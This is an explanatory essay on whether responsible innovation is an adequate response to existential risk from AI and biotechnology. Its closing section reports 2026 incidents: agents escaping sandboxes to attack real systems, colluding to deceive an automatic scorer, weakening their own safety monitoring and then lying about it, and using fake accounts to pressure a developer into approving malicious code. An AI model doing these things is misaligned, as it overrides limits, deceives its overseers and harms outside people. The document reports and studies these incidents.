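# Is responsible innovation an adequate response to existential risk from AI and biotechnology?

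## What is responsible innovation, and what would make it adequate?

Responsible innovation is an approach to governing research and new technology. Its supporters want scientists, companies, funders and the public to think through a technology's effects while it is still being developed, and to be ready to change course before it does harm. It emerged in European and British science policy around 2010, after decades of argument over nuclear power, genetically modified crops and nanotechnology. The European Union made it a theme of Horizon 2020, its main research funding programme from 2014 to 2020, and Britain's public funders still recommend it to the researchers they support.

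Those arguments mostly concerned damage that a society could survive. Other writers hold that some work in AI and biotechnology could end human civilisation or permanently cripple it. Some of them want to stop or delay particular lines of research, while others want governments to deal with the largest risks before anything else. Whether responsible innovation is an adequate response depends on what the approach includes, what counts as an existential risk, and how high the standard for adequacy is.

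### The framework and its four dimensions

One of the two best-known definitions of responsible innovation comes from René von Schomberg, an official at the European Commission. In *Why Responsible Innovation?* (2019), he restated his 2013 definition, which describes a transparent, interactive process in which "societal actors and innovators become mutually responsive to each other" about whether an innovation and its products are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable.

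Von Schomberg distinguishes this from "responsible development", a stated aim of the large American and European nanotechnology programmes of the 2000s. Those programmes started from a technology and studied its safety, its ethics and the gaps in its regulation. He would start from what people want out of research, such as food security or a medicine that drug companies have no reason to develop, and then ask which technology could deliver it. Preventing harm is part of his scheme, but he says the scheme is not "solely risk-focused" and gives much of his attention to useful innovations that markets fail to produce.

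The other definition, which is British, comes from *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013) by Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten. They described responsible innovation as "taking care of the future through collective stewardship of science and innovation" in the present, and divided that stewardship into four dimensions: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness.

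Anticipation means working out what a technology might lead to, including unintended effects, without claiming to predict what will happen. Precision agriculture, for instance, uses drones, sensors and unmanned tractors. This equipment could serve vast farms that agribusinesses run remotely, or a mix of large and small farms that share their data. Von Schomberg thinks much will depend on who owns the data, and people who see this early still have time to decide that.

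Reflexivity is the habit of examining one's own motives and assumptions, and those of one's institution. A virologist who plans to make a flu strain spread more easily, on the grounds that the results will help vaccine makers, would have to ask how often such results have helped them, and how much the prospect of a prominent publication motivates the plan. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, add that this questioning must be done in public, because private self-examination does little to hold anyone to account.

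Inclusion brings in people who would not normally have a say. *Responsible innovation*, a guidance page from the body that oversees Britain's research councils (UKRI), gives the example of quantum computing, where a study of the likely challenges led to a public dialogue on the technology.

Responsiveness is the willingness to act on the findings of the other three dimensions, which otherwise lead only to discussion. For example, a funder might withhold money for a field trial until the team has answered the objections to it, which is roughly what happened to SPICE, a British geoengineering project.

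Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten's 2013 framework includes moratoriums among its techniques for responsiveness, alongside regulation, standards and stage-gates (reviews that a project must pass before its next phase). The framework therefore allows for halting work as well as proceeding with care, and critics who treat it as the opposite of restraint have misread it. However, it sets no level of danger at which a moratorium becomes compulsory, and it gives nobody the authority to impose one on people outside the process.

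Funders apply the approach even more gently. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), one of the British councils, has turned the dimensions into four verbs: anticipate, reflect, engage, act. In guidance last updated in January 2026, it recommends that all researchers show commitment to these principles. But it says it does not wish to be prescriptive, and that detailed consideration may be required in some areas of research and "premature or even unwarranted" in others. UKRI also aims to use responsible innovation to reduce barriers to the adoption of new technology. That aim is compatible with avoiding harm when the technology is a heat pump, but the two conflict where wide adoption is itself the hazard.

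### Three uses of "responsible"

People in this debate use "responsible" to mean at least three different things, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about another.

The academic and funding framework described above is still in use. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, a 2026 paper on how scientists should use AI tools, extends the four dimensions to that purpose. It turns anticipation into monitoring indicators, reflexivity into a duty to disclose, inclusion into a condition that the rules must not shut out poorly funded researchers, and responsiveness into requirements that vary with career stage. These rules are sensible for a university, but they also support Genus and Stirling's worry that responsible innovation can shrink into deciding how to carry out research that others have already chosen.

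"Responsible AI" is a set of principles for AI systems and the institutions around them. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) measures how far countries have put the conditions for it in place. It applies the term to AI that people build, use and govern with respect for human rights, without harming or excluding anyone, and for the benefit of the public. Extinction would certainly violate those principles, but the index was motivated by concerns about access to public services, jobs, education and healthcare, and a country could score well on it without any means of stopping a dangerous training run.

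The third use is AI companies' safety frameworks, which are published policies stating which capabilities a company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, and that most risk management in the industry remained voluntary. Of the three uses, these policies most directly address the hazards that worry the critics. In one respect they are also the furthest from the 2013 framework, because a company can write and revise its policy without consulting the public about whether to build the model at all.

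### The dilemma of control

All of these efforts run into the dilemma of control, which the British scholar David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him.

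Nuclear power followed this pattern. Governments and companies built plants throughout the 1950s and 1960s but, as von Schomberg recounts, did not acknowledge until the early 1970s that they had no solution for storing the waste those plants were already producing.

More research at the start would help, but only up to a point. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, explains that a technology's effects become visible as people build it into products, deploy it, scale it up and integrate it into the economy. The same steps make it hard to remove, so people tend to lose control over a technology as they learn about its effects.

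Collingridge's response to the dilemma was to make decisions corrigible, meaning that people could find their errors and reverse them cheaply. He recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that still perform tolerably when something goes wrong, and preferring many small units to a few huge ones that tie up capital for decades. Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation constantly cite the dilemma but make little use of this practical advice. Those writers mostly propose earlier public engagement and more reflective researchers, which help with the shortage of early knowledge but do much less about entrenchment or the power of those who profit from it.

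AI has its own version of Collingridge's problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm, but if they act early they may entrench measures that do not work. Collingridge's short statement of the problem leaves out this second risk.

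### Existential risk, restraint and prioritisation

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be among the worst events in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt, because the loss would not be permanent.

Definitions of existential risk vary. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written by a large group of mostly Chinese companies and institutes with foreign contributors, puts "catastrophic and existential risks" into a single category. The category covers consequences that are widespread, hard to reverse and a possible threat to humanity's long-term survival and development. Its main examples are loss of control over autonomous systems, deception, self-replication and the spread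 of dangerous capabilities. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the dominant school in the field defines existential risk by the loss of very large quantities of value, and so builds in ethical assumptions that most people do not share. Under that kind of definition, it might count as a catastrophe if humanity survived in comfort but never advanced any further. This objection partly applies to the half of the definition about lost prospects, though not to the half about extinction.

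Restraint and prioritisation are different responses to existential risk. Restraint means deliberately forgoing, delaying or restricting research, development or release because of its risks. Prioritisation means putting existential risks ahead of other concerns in attention, funding and policy, with or without restraint.

A person can accept prioritisation and reject restraint. In 2023, many prominent researchers signed a short statement, reprinted in Freethink's *If We're Going to Label AI an "Extinction Risk"* (2023), that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Even this prioritisation is mild, since "alongside" places AI among the top concerns rather than first. The signatories did not call for a halt, so someone who runs an AI company could sign without contradiction. In a 2016 essay for the Institute for Ethics and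 Emerging Technologies (IEET), Steve Fuller similarly described the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did more than most to establish existential risk as a subject, as having no wish to stop AI research and as believing that people could prevent the worst outcomes if they acted in time.

Conversely, someone may want to ban the editing of human embryos because they think it violates human dignity, and have no view about extinction.

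### What "adequate" could mean

"Adequate" has three senses here, and each calls for different evidence.

Responsible innovation might be sufficient alone, meaning that a world which practised it well would need no other protection from existential risk. One plausible route to catastrophe that it fails to block is enough to refute this claim. It might instead be necessary but insufficient, meaning that other measures, such as binding law or treaties, are also needed but would fail without it. A defender of this claim has to identify something the other measures cannot supply, perhaps the public consent that makes a ban last. Or it might be the best feasible option, which it could be despite leaving a large risk if every alternative is unworkable or leaves a larger one. A critic who identifies a risk the framework does not address has refuted the claim that it is sufficient, but may not have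 shown that any alternative is better.

Four tests bear on all three senses.

The European record is mixed on whether responsible innovation works before the first disaster. Von Schomberg points out that regulations were in place before genetically modified organisms came into use in the 1990s. But the major overhaul of how Europe handles risk came after "mad cow disease" and other food crises. For harms that are widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference recommends safeguards before deployment: tests for dangerous capabilities, thresholds fixed in advance, and the means to roll a system back or shut it down.

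One test of responsible innovation is whether it works under competition, since a developer who pauses to consult the public may lose ground to one who does not. *Design Concept* (2026), a proposal for helping technology workers reflect on geopolitics, notes that initiatives in responsible innovation and responsible AI rarely address the subject, so they offer little to reassure a company or government that fears falling behind.

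One test of adequacy is whether responsible innovation works against people who ignore it. A funder's guidance only influences people who want the funder's money, so it does not affect a privately financed laboratory that never applies, let alone a terrorist group.

One test of adequacy is whether responsible innovation can keep up with the technology. Writers on regulation use the term "pacing problem" for technology's tendency to change faster than law, and *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma and Technological Determinism* (2018) treats Collingridge's dilemma as, in a sense, the same problem. A public dialogue can take months to organise and report, and by then an AI model under discussion may have a successor.

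### The main positions

Some critics think responsible innovation already goes too far. *The Luddites' Veto*, published in the American libertarian magazine Reason, draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in 1988 that making it harder to try new things is itself dangerous because existing hazards then continue to do harm. Others would rely on ordinary governance. A Noema essay argues that extinction from a rogue AI is extremely unlikely, and that researchers can lower even that risk by working on present problems, without making it a global priority. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp likewise want the debate to shift from speculation about future AI to who is accountable for the systems that companies and governments use. At the other extreme, some people would halt the most dangerous work. Intermediate views include differential technology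 development, which means bringing forward technologies that reduce risk and delaying those that raise it.

| Position | What its holders would do | What they would hold back | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | Let people experiment and correct what goes wrong | Very little | Societies survive their mistakes |
| Ordinary governance | Apply law, accountability and safety checks to present systems | Products that break the rules | Present problems and extreme ones share remedies |
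| Responsible innovation | Steer research through the four dimensions | Individual projects, case by case | Developers take part and will change course |
| Prioritisation without restraint | Put existential risks first in funding and policy | Nothing, necessarily | Safety work can keep up with the hazard |
| Differential technology development | Speed up protective technologies and slow dangerous ones | Selected technologies | People can tell the two apart in time |
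| Halt | Stop a line of work for a set time or until it meets stated conditions | The whole line of work | Enough countries and companies comply |

A government can choose different rows for different technologies. It might leave most gene therapy to ordinary regulation, run public dialogues on engineered crops, and forbid a small class of experiments on viruses.

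## Why might learning from mistakes fail with existential risks?

People have made most technologies safer by using them, suffering accidents and correcting what went wrong. In the early 1950s, three de Havilland Comets, the first model of commercial jet, broke up in flight. The manufacturer strengthened the cabin against metal fatigue, and its competitors designed their own jets with those failures in mind. Nielsen (2026) reports in *Which Future?* that airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50 over the past fifty years.

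People who favour trial and error can point to many records like this one. Writers on existential risk mostly accept the history, but are little reassured by it when a technology's first serious accident could leave no chance to learn from it.

### The argument from irreversibility

Their argument has four premises:

1. Most safety has come from accidents followed by correction.
2. An existential catastrophe allows no correction, because nobody survives it or the survivors never recover.
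3. People could plausibly develop a technology capable of causing one.
4. Markets, smaller accidents and existing institutions would not reliably stop it beforehand.

If all four are true, protection has to work the first time, and people have to build it before they have seen the harm.

In *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, a chapter for the British government's chief scientific adviser, Beckstead and Ord (2014) point out that average British income rose more than sevenfold in 150 years while life expectancy doubled to about 80. Those figures already reflect the harm from industrial accidents and dangerous products, so the ordinary risks of new technology have been small compared with its benefits. However, they think governments cannot rely on trial and error for risks that could threaten much of the world or human survival, and must prepare while the threat is still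 uncertain.

The second premise comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Societies have repeatedly faced dangerous animals, poisonous foods, car crashes, epidemics and wars, and these experiences shaped people's habits for handling danger. But no one has ever experienced an existential catastrophe and then adjusted to it. Bostrom concluded that the reactive approach, "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience", is unworkable for existential risks.

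Almost by definition, people cannot learn from an existential catastrophe after it happens, but they can learn from smaller failures of the same kind. Bostrom noted, for example, that minor meteor impacts help scientists estimate the odds of a large one. Collingridge's advice to keep decisions corrigible works only if survivable errors come first and people recognise them as warnings.

Getting something right the first time is difficult even for very able people. In 1954, American scientists tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. According to Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), they had calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in it would contribute nothing. Fallout poisoned nearby islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Physicists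 had earlier calculated, correctly, that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the atmosphere. The bomb's designers could fix the lithium error before their next test, but if the atmosphere calculation had been wrong, nobody would have survived to correct it.

Bostrom argues in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that the chance of a serious flaw in a safety analysis may be much larger than the risk it reports. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such analyses is badly wrong, and disaster has a 1% chance when that happens. A decision-maker should assume a risk of about one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the published figure.

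In the same paper, Bostrom warns that few institutions can respond sensibly to hypothetical dangers, and that clumsy attempts can easily backfire. Governments might use speculative threats to excuse aggression, oppressive security agencies or curbs on civil liberties, which could raise existential risk. The irreversibility of an existential catastrophe is a reason to look for protection in advance, but each precaution still has to be justified on its own merits.

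In responsible innovation, anticipation means looking for danger in advance, and Beckstead and Ord use the framework to criticise complacent experts. In 2009, a panel of about 20 leading AI researchers met under the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The panel reported overall scepticism that humans would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale, and suggested telling the public how unlikely this was. Beckstead and Ord object that the panel included nobody who held these worries and gave no reasons for dismissing them, contrary to responsible innovation's standard advice on inclusion.

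### How vulnerable is the world?

The third premise requires a technology that could do this much damage. Humanity's long survival is some evidence that the risk from nature is low. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, and Beckstead and Ord calculate that humanity would have had less than a 2% chance of lasting this long if natural hazards had a 1-in-500 chance of wiping it out each century. There is no comparable record for human inventions. The world has gone 81 years since Nagasaki without another nuclear attack, but it would have had a 44% chance of doing so even if the annual risk had been 1%.

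Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main illustration begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. A real atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could hardly persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. If the government banned physics, the expelled students would try to guess why. After the first few cities had burned, the authorities might confiscate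 glass and batteries, but broken glass would still be easy to find.

People in this story learn from the first disaster, and some survive it. But they cannot un-invent the method, and news of the first attack would suggest it to others. Learning from mistakes can therefore fail even without extinction, if nobody has a workable way to correct them.

Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

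Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. This threshold is well short of extinction, so the hypothesis could be true without an existential catastrophe following. He leaves open whether it is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

The more a weapon can destroy in a single use, the harder it can be to make and still leave the world vulnerable. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small atomic bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could make a pathogen in a year that killed billions from a single release, one successful group would be enough to cause a global catastrophe.

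Besides making weapons cheap, a technology might give powerful states a strong reason to strike first, or reward millions of people for slightly harmful acts that add up to ruin, as a much more severe version of global warming would. An experiment might also have a hidden danger. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's calculations had shown a 1% chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would have settled the matter. The project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. People who understand that a mistake would be irreversible can still take the risk if they think a rival will.

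In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) defines a "recipe for ruin" as a simple, inexpensive recipe that an individual or small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. He calls a recipe "dominant" if it is extremely hard to defend against, no matter what other technologies exist. An inexpensive recipe for making a large black hole on Earth would qualify, though he finds this implausible. He takes self-replicating microscopic machines more seriously.

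Nobody knows of a recipe for ruin today. Nielsen expects that someone will eventually discover one and that superintelligence would speed up the discovery, but he offers no detailed argument. He suspects that people's views depend on their training, and that physicists and chemists have a better sense than economists of how much lies hidden in the physical world. He says a detailed case is hard to make because describing a route to extinction may help someone follow it, and any route that people can already describe did not need a superintelligence to find it. These are fair explanations for why public evidence is thin, but they would hold equally well if no such recipe existed, so they should not make anyone more confident that one does.

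By 2026, Nielsen thought it was more useful to ask "how vulnerable is the world?" than whether the hypothesis was true. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous harm but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. He thinks that, because of bioengineering, smaller actors can now plausibly cause world-changing destruction for much less money. Vulnerability also depends on what else people have built. A pathogen that would devastate one population might barely affect another that was already immune, and a missile shield is more useful if it is built before the missiles.

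This version of the question is more useful to a government, which can make the world less vulnerable without first deciding whether the urn contains a black ball. It also weakens the original argument a little, because people may get some warning if vulnerability rises gradually.

### Why markets may not supply the protection

The Comet's makers had an obvious reason to correct its faults. Nielsen calls protection "market-supplied" when companies have a short-term commercial interest in providing it. Airlines do, because the victims of a plane crash are their customers and everyone hears about it. Nielsen once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what one change he would make if he were free to choose. He said he would turn the seats to face backwards, which passengers hate but which would be very slightly safer. If that was his top priority, the industry has probably dealt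 with its larger problems.

The harm from asbestos took so long to appear that buyers could not judge the danger and sellers lost little by ignoring it. Nielsen calls protection from such harms "non-market safety". Companies have no short-term interest in supplying it, because the damage is delayed, is hard to trace or falls on other people.

Refrigerators have posed both kinds of danger. Early models used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chemicals called CFCs. These were safer for households but damaged the ozone layer. Scientists took decades to understand the damage, and no customer would have paid to prevent it. Governments agreed by treaty to replace CFCs. Nielsen thinks it helped that Du Pont, the largest CFC manufacturer, had begun looking for substitutes more than ten years earlier and stood to profit from the change.

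He expects the worst AI and biological harms to resemble asbestos and CFCs more than air crashes. A model's dangerous capabilities may go unnoticed for a long time. If they come from knowledge that many groups built up together, nobody will be able to attribute the harm to one company. The same model may help design medicines and pathogens. He doubts that a company that takes credit for a new drug will accept responsibility when someone builds on its methods to make something lethal.

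AI companies correct failures that customers can see. In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users to post racial slurs, and Nielsen thinks the embarrassment encouraged later developers to train such behaviour out of their models. He counts this as safety supplied by the market, and believes it also speeds up AI development.

Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion from the economics of public goods, as do Beckstead and Ord. Lowering the risk of extinction benefits everyone, including those who paid nothing. A country with a twentieth of the world's people would bear the whole cost of its own precautions but receive about a twentieth of the benefit, or far less if future generations count. Beckstead and Ord add that regulation is politically difficult because its costs fall on a few industries that will notice them, while the people it saves may never know they were saved.

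Economists often recommend taxing an activity in proportion to the damage it does. Nielsen thinks this is worth trying for narrow AI harms, but the right tax on a system able to wipe out humanity would be practically unlimited. Governments struggle to price even familiar harms. Under Obama, Trump and Biden, American officials valued the damage from a tonne of carbon emissions at roughly $50, less than $10 and over $200, respectively.

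Non-market safety may still be possible. Nielsen ranks the ozone treaties among humanity's greatest achievements, and thinks people respond better the worse they expect a threat to be. Anticipating a disaster can therefore prompt some of the safety improvements that accidents prompt in aviation. But people have to agree about what is coming, and with superintelligence Nielsen sees "enormous barriers to agreeing on the threat".

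### One mistaken actor is enough

One person who misjudges a danger can undo the caution of everyone who judges it correctly. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take a step that affects all the others. They show that if each person acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is good for the group.

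Suppose ten laboratories could each carry out a dangerous experiment, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). With fifty laboratories, that chance is about 92%. To reduce the risk from ten laboratories to 5%, each would have to cut its error rate to about 0.5%.

The unilateralist's curse resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, which is where Armstrong (2016) starts in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*. The winner of an auction valued the item more than any other bidder did, and so may well have paid too much. Similarly, the laboratory that goes ahead is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. Schubert (2022), in an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives as examples the introduction of rabbits to Australia, leaks of information about weapons, and the possibility that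 one country might alter the climate by itself. Other laboratories would learn from an accident involving an ordinary hazard, but they would have no chance to learn from an existential one.

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone. A group might vote, or its members might defer to the majority. Requiring two of the ten laboratories to judge the experiment safe before anyone could perform it would reduce the chance of a mistake from 40% to about 9%, and requiring six would reduce it to about three in a million.

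Such rules can block useful work, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without wider consent. Suppose an experiment is safe and useful, but all ten laboratories must approve it, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. At least one will block it about 40% of the time. This would be a bad way to run ordinary medical research. The rule is easier to defend where a wrong approval could do irreversible harm and a wrong refusal would cause delay, although delay can also lead to deaths.

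The 40% figure is also correct only if the laboratories make their mistakes independently. If they read the same papers and share the same assumptions, their errors will tend to coincide. If ten laboratories always agreed, their combined risk would be 5%, the same as for one.

### Would people have many chances to intervene?

Critics of the argument reply that one error could not end humanity, because people would have many chances to stop a catastrophe. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, makes this case about a rogue superintelligence. Three of them are academics in Montreal, and Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google.

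Richards and colleagues point out that AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and data centres. A superintelligence would presumably recognise this and want to keep humans alive, unless machines had already taken over mining, shipping and other logistics, power generation and chip-making. People would have to automate all of those industries first, and could reconsider at each major step. They could also refuse to give AI control over weapons of mass destruction, or to build more data centres. Richards and colleagues conclude that humanity would know in advance if the danger were becoming credible. They still support some research on extinction.

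In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set this argument out in premises and distinguish the checkpoints before superintelligence from those after it. They think the later ones would offer little protection. A system that far exceeded humans at planning and persuasion could earn money on financial markets, hack into weapons facilities and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. This objection is strong against such an AI, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the AI would be that capable. A system only somewhat better than people at most tasks might still need them to run the chip factories.

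They think the earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build such a system at all, is more promising, but doubt that people would use it well. Developers cannot reliably predict a new model's abilities, so they may not recognise a dangerous model. Even if some do, others may have commercial reasons to play down the risk. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, but no leading laboratory joined.

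This disagreement matters because checkpoints offer much less protection if a single cause can disable them all. Suppose that five checkpoints stand between a dangerous project and catastrophe, and that each stops 80% of the projects that reach it. If they work independently, 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, of projects get through. If there is also a 5% chance that a single cause disables all five, the overall risk rises to about 5%, more than 150 times as high. Adding another five checkpoints would barely reduce that risk if the same cause could disable them too.

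Several things could make all the checkpoints fail together. An AI system that could deceive its testers might pass every review. Fear of a competitor might lead each company and regulator in turn to let a project continue, and a false belief shared by most experts would mislead them all. Shared beliefs therefore weaken a series of checkpoints, even though they made the ten laboratories safer because fewer of them would break ranks. Small risks also add up across projects, even when failures are independent. If each of a hundred dangerous projects had a 0.03% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one did would be about 3%.

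Many of the chances to stop an engineered pathogen come before its release, when someone is trying to obtain the design, the DNA and a laboratory. Bostrom suggests adding another by having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting people own synthesis machines. Once a contagious virus is spreading, people can only try to limit the harm, for example by isolating patients and developing vaccines.

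Swoboda and colleagues also examine an argument that gives responsible innovation a larger role. On this view, AI can threaten human existence only through human failings such as carelessness or malice. Responsible innovation and similar practices already give people reason to work on those failings, so there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios of machine takeover. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most. They add that several groups, each behaving sensibly, might produce results that are dangerous only in combination.

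Few people in this debate deny that accidents have taught societies much about safety, or that extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. The dispute is about whether people could plausibly develop a technology this destructive (the third premise) and whether anything would stop it in time (the fourth). For biotechnology, much depends on whether a small group could make a pathogen far worse than any natural one. For AI, the most important questions are whether lesser failures would come before a fatal one, and whether the companies and governments that saw them would change course.

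## What does the evidence on AI hazards show?

In 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by using software on their own, caused a series of accidents. They broke into other organisations' computers, cheated on tests and used fake accounts to pressure a stranger. None of these accidents came close to threatening human survival, but they help show whether lesser failures give warning of worse ones and how well developers control the systems they build.

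### Capability and its pace

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person. In March 2025 it reported that the length of the tasks the best models could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, to roughly an hour. By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a person a day or more, and METR is running short of tests that are hard enough. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were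 also becoming harder to measure.

AI has also solved problems that experts had not. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Earlier that year, one researcher and a Claude model found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate for an American digital signature standard that had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, the attack took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Nobody was using HAWK yet, but a model that can find such a flaw may also find flaws in systems that people rely on.

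### Two routes to catastrophe

Most accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe involve either loss of control or misuse.

In a loss of control, an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and they cannot stop it. For this to happen, the system must have aims or habits that conflict with what its developers want, which researchers call misalignment. It must also be skilled enough to pursue those aims against opposition, and have money, computers or other means of affecting the world, whether people provided them or it took them. Finally, people must fail to notice or correct the problem in time. Even a system without malice might resist people because it treats their objections as an obstacle to finishing a task.

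In misuse, a person supplies the harmful aim, and the model only has to be capable and either compliant or easy to trick. Solving misalignment would not necessarily prevent misuse, because a model that faithfully does what its user wants is also useful to a terrorist. Developers therefore train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch requests the models fail to refuse.

These safeguards work most of the time. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record that the security company launched in December 2026, covers attempts to get help with chemical weapons. A single attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting past the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. But attackers can keep trying, and if attempts were independent, twelve at 5.7% would give them about an even chance of getting through at least once. Even if one succeeds,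 the answer may be wrong, or no better than what the attacker could find in a library. How much AI adds to what people could already do with biological weapons is a large question in itself.

### What agents did in 2026

The best-known accident happened in July, when OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The agents escaped their sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from other systems, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, where they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later.

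Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable", though he considered its direct effects minor, according to Information Age in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI later described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

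OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. At the end of July, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic announced that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a fourth, from January, which came to light in August while staff were collecting files for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. It found no other incident as serious.

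In all four cases, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The models may therefore have believed that their targets were not real. Anthropic tested this explanation by editing one transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm, so confusion about the setting cannot be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, which may have let them go on believing that the exercise was simulated, and a reckless willingness to do harm in order to complete a narrow task.

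Mythos 5 behaved worst in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The institute deliberately gave it internet access and asked it to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum reports in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

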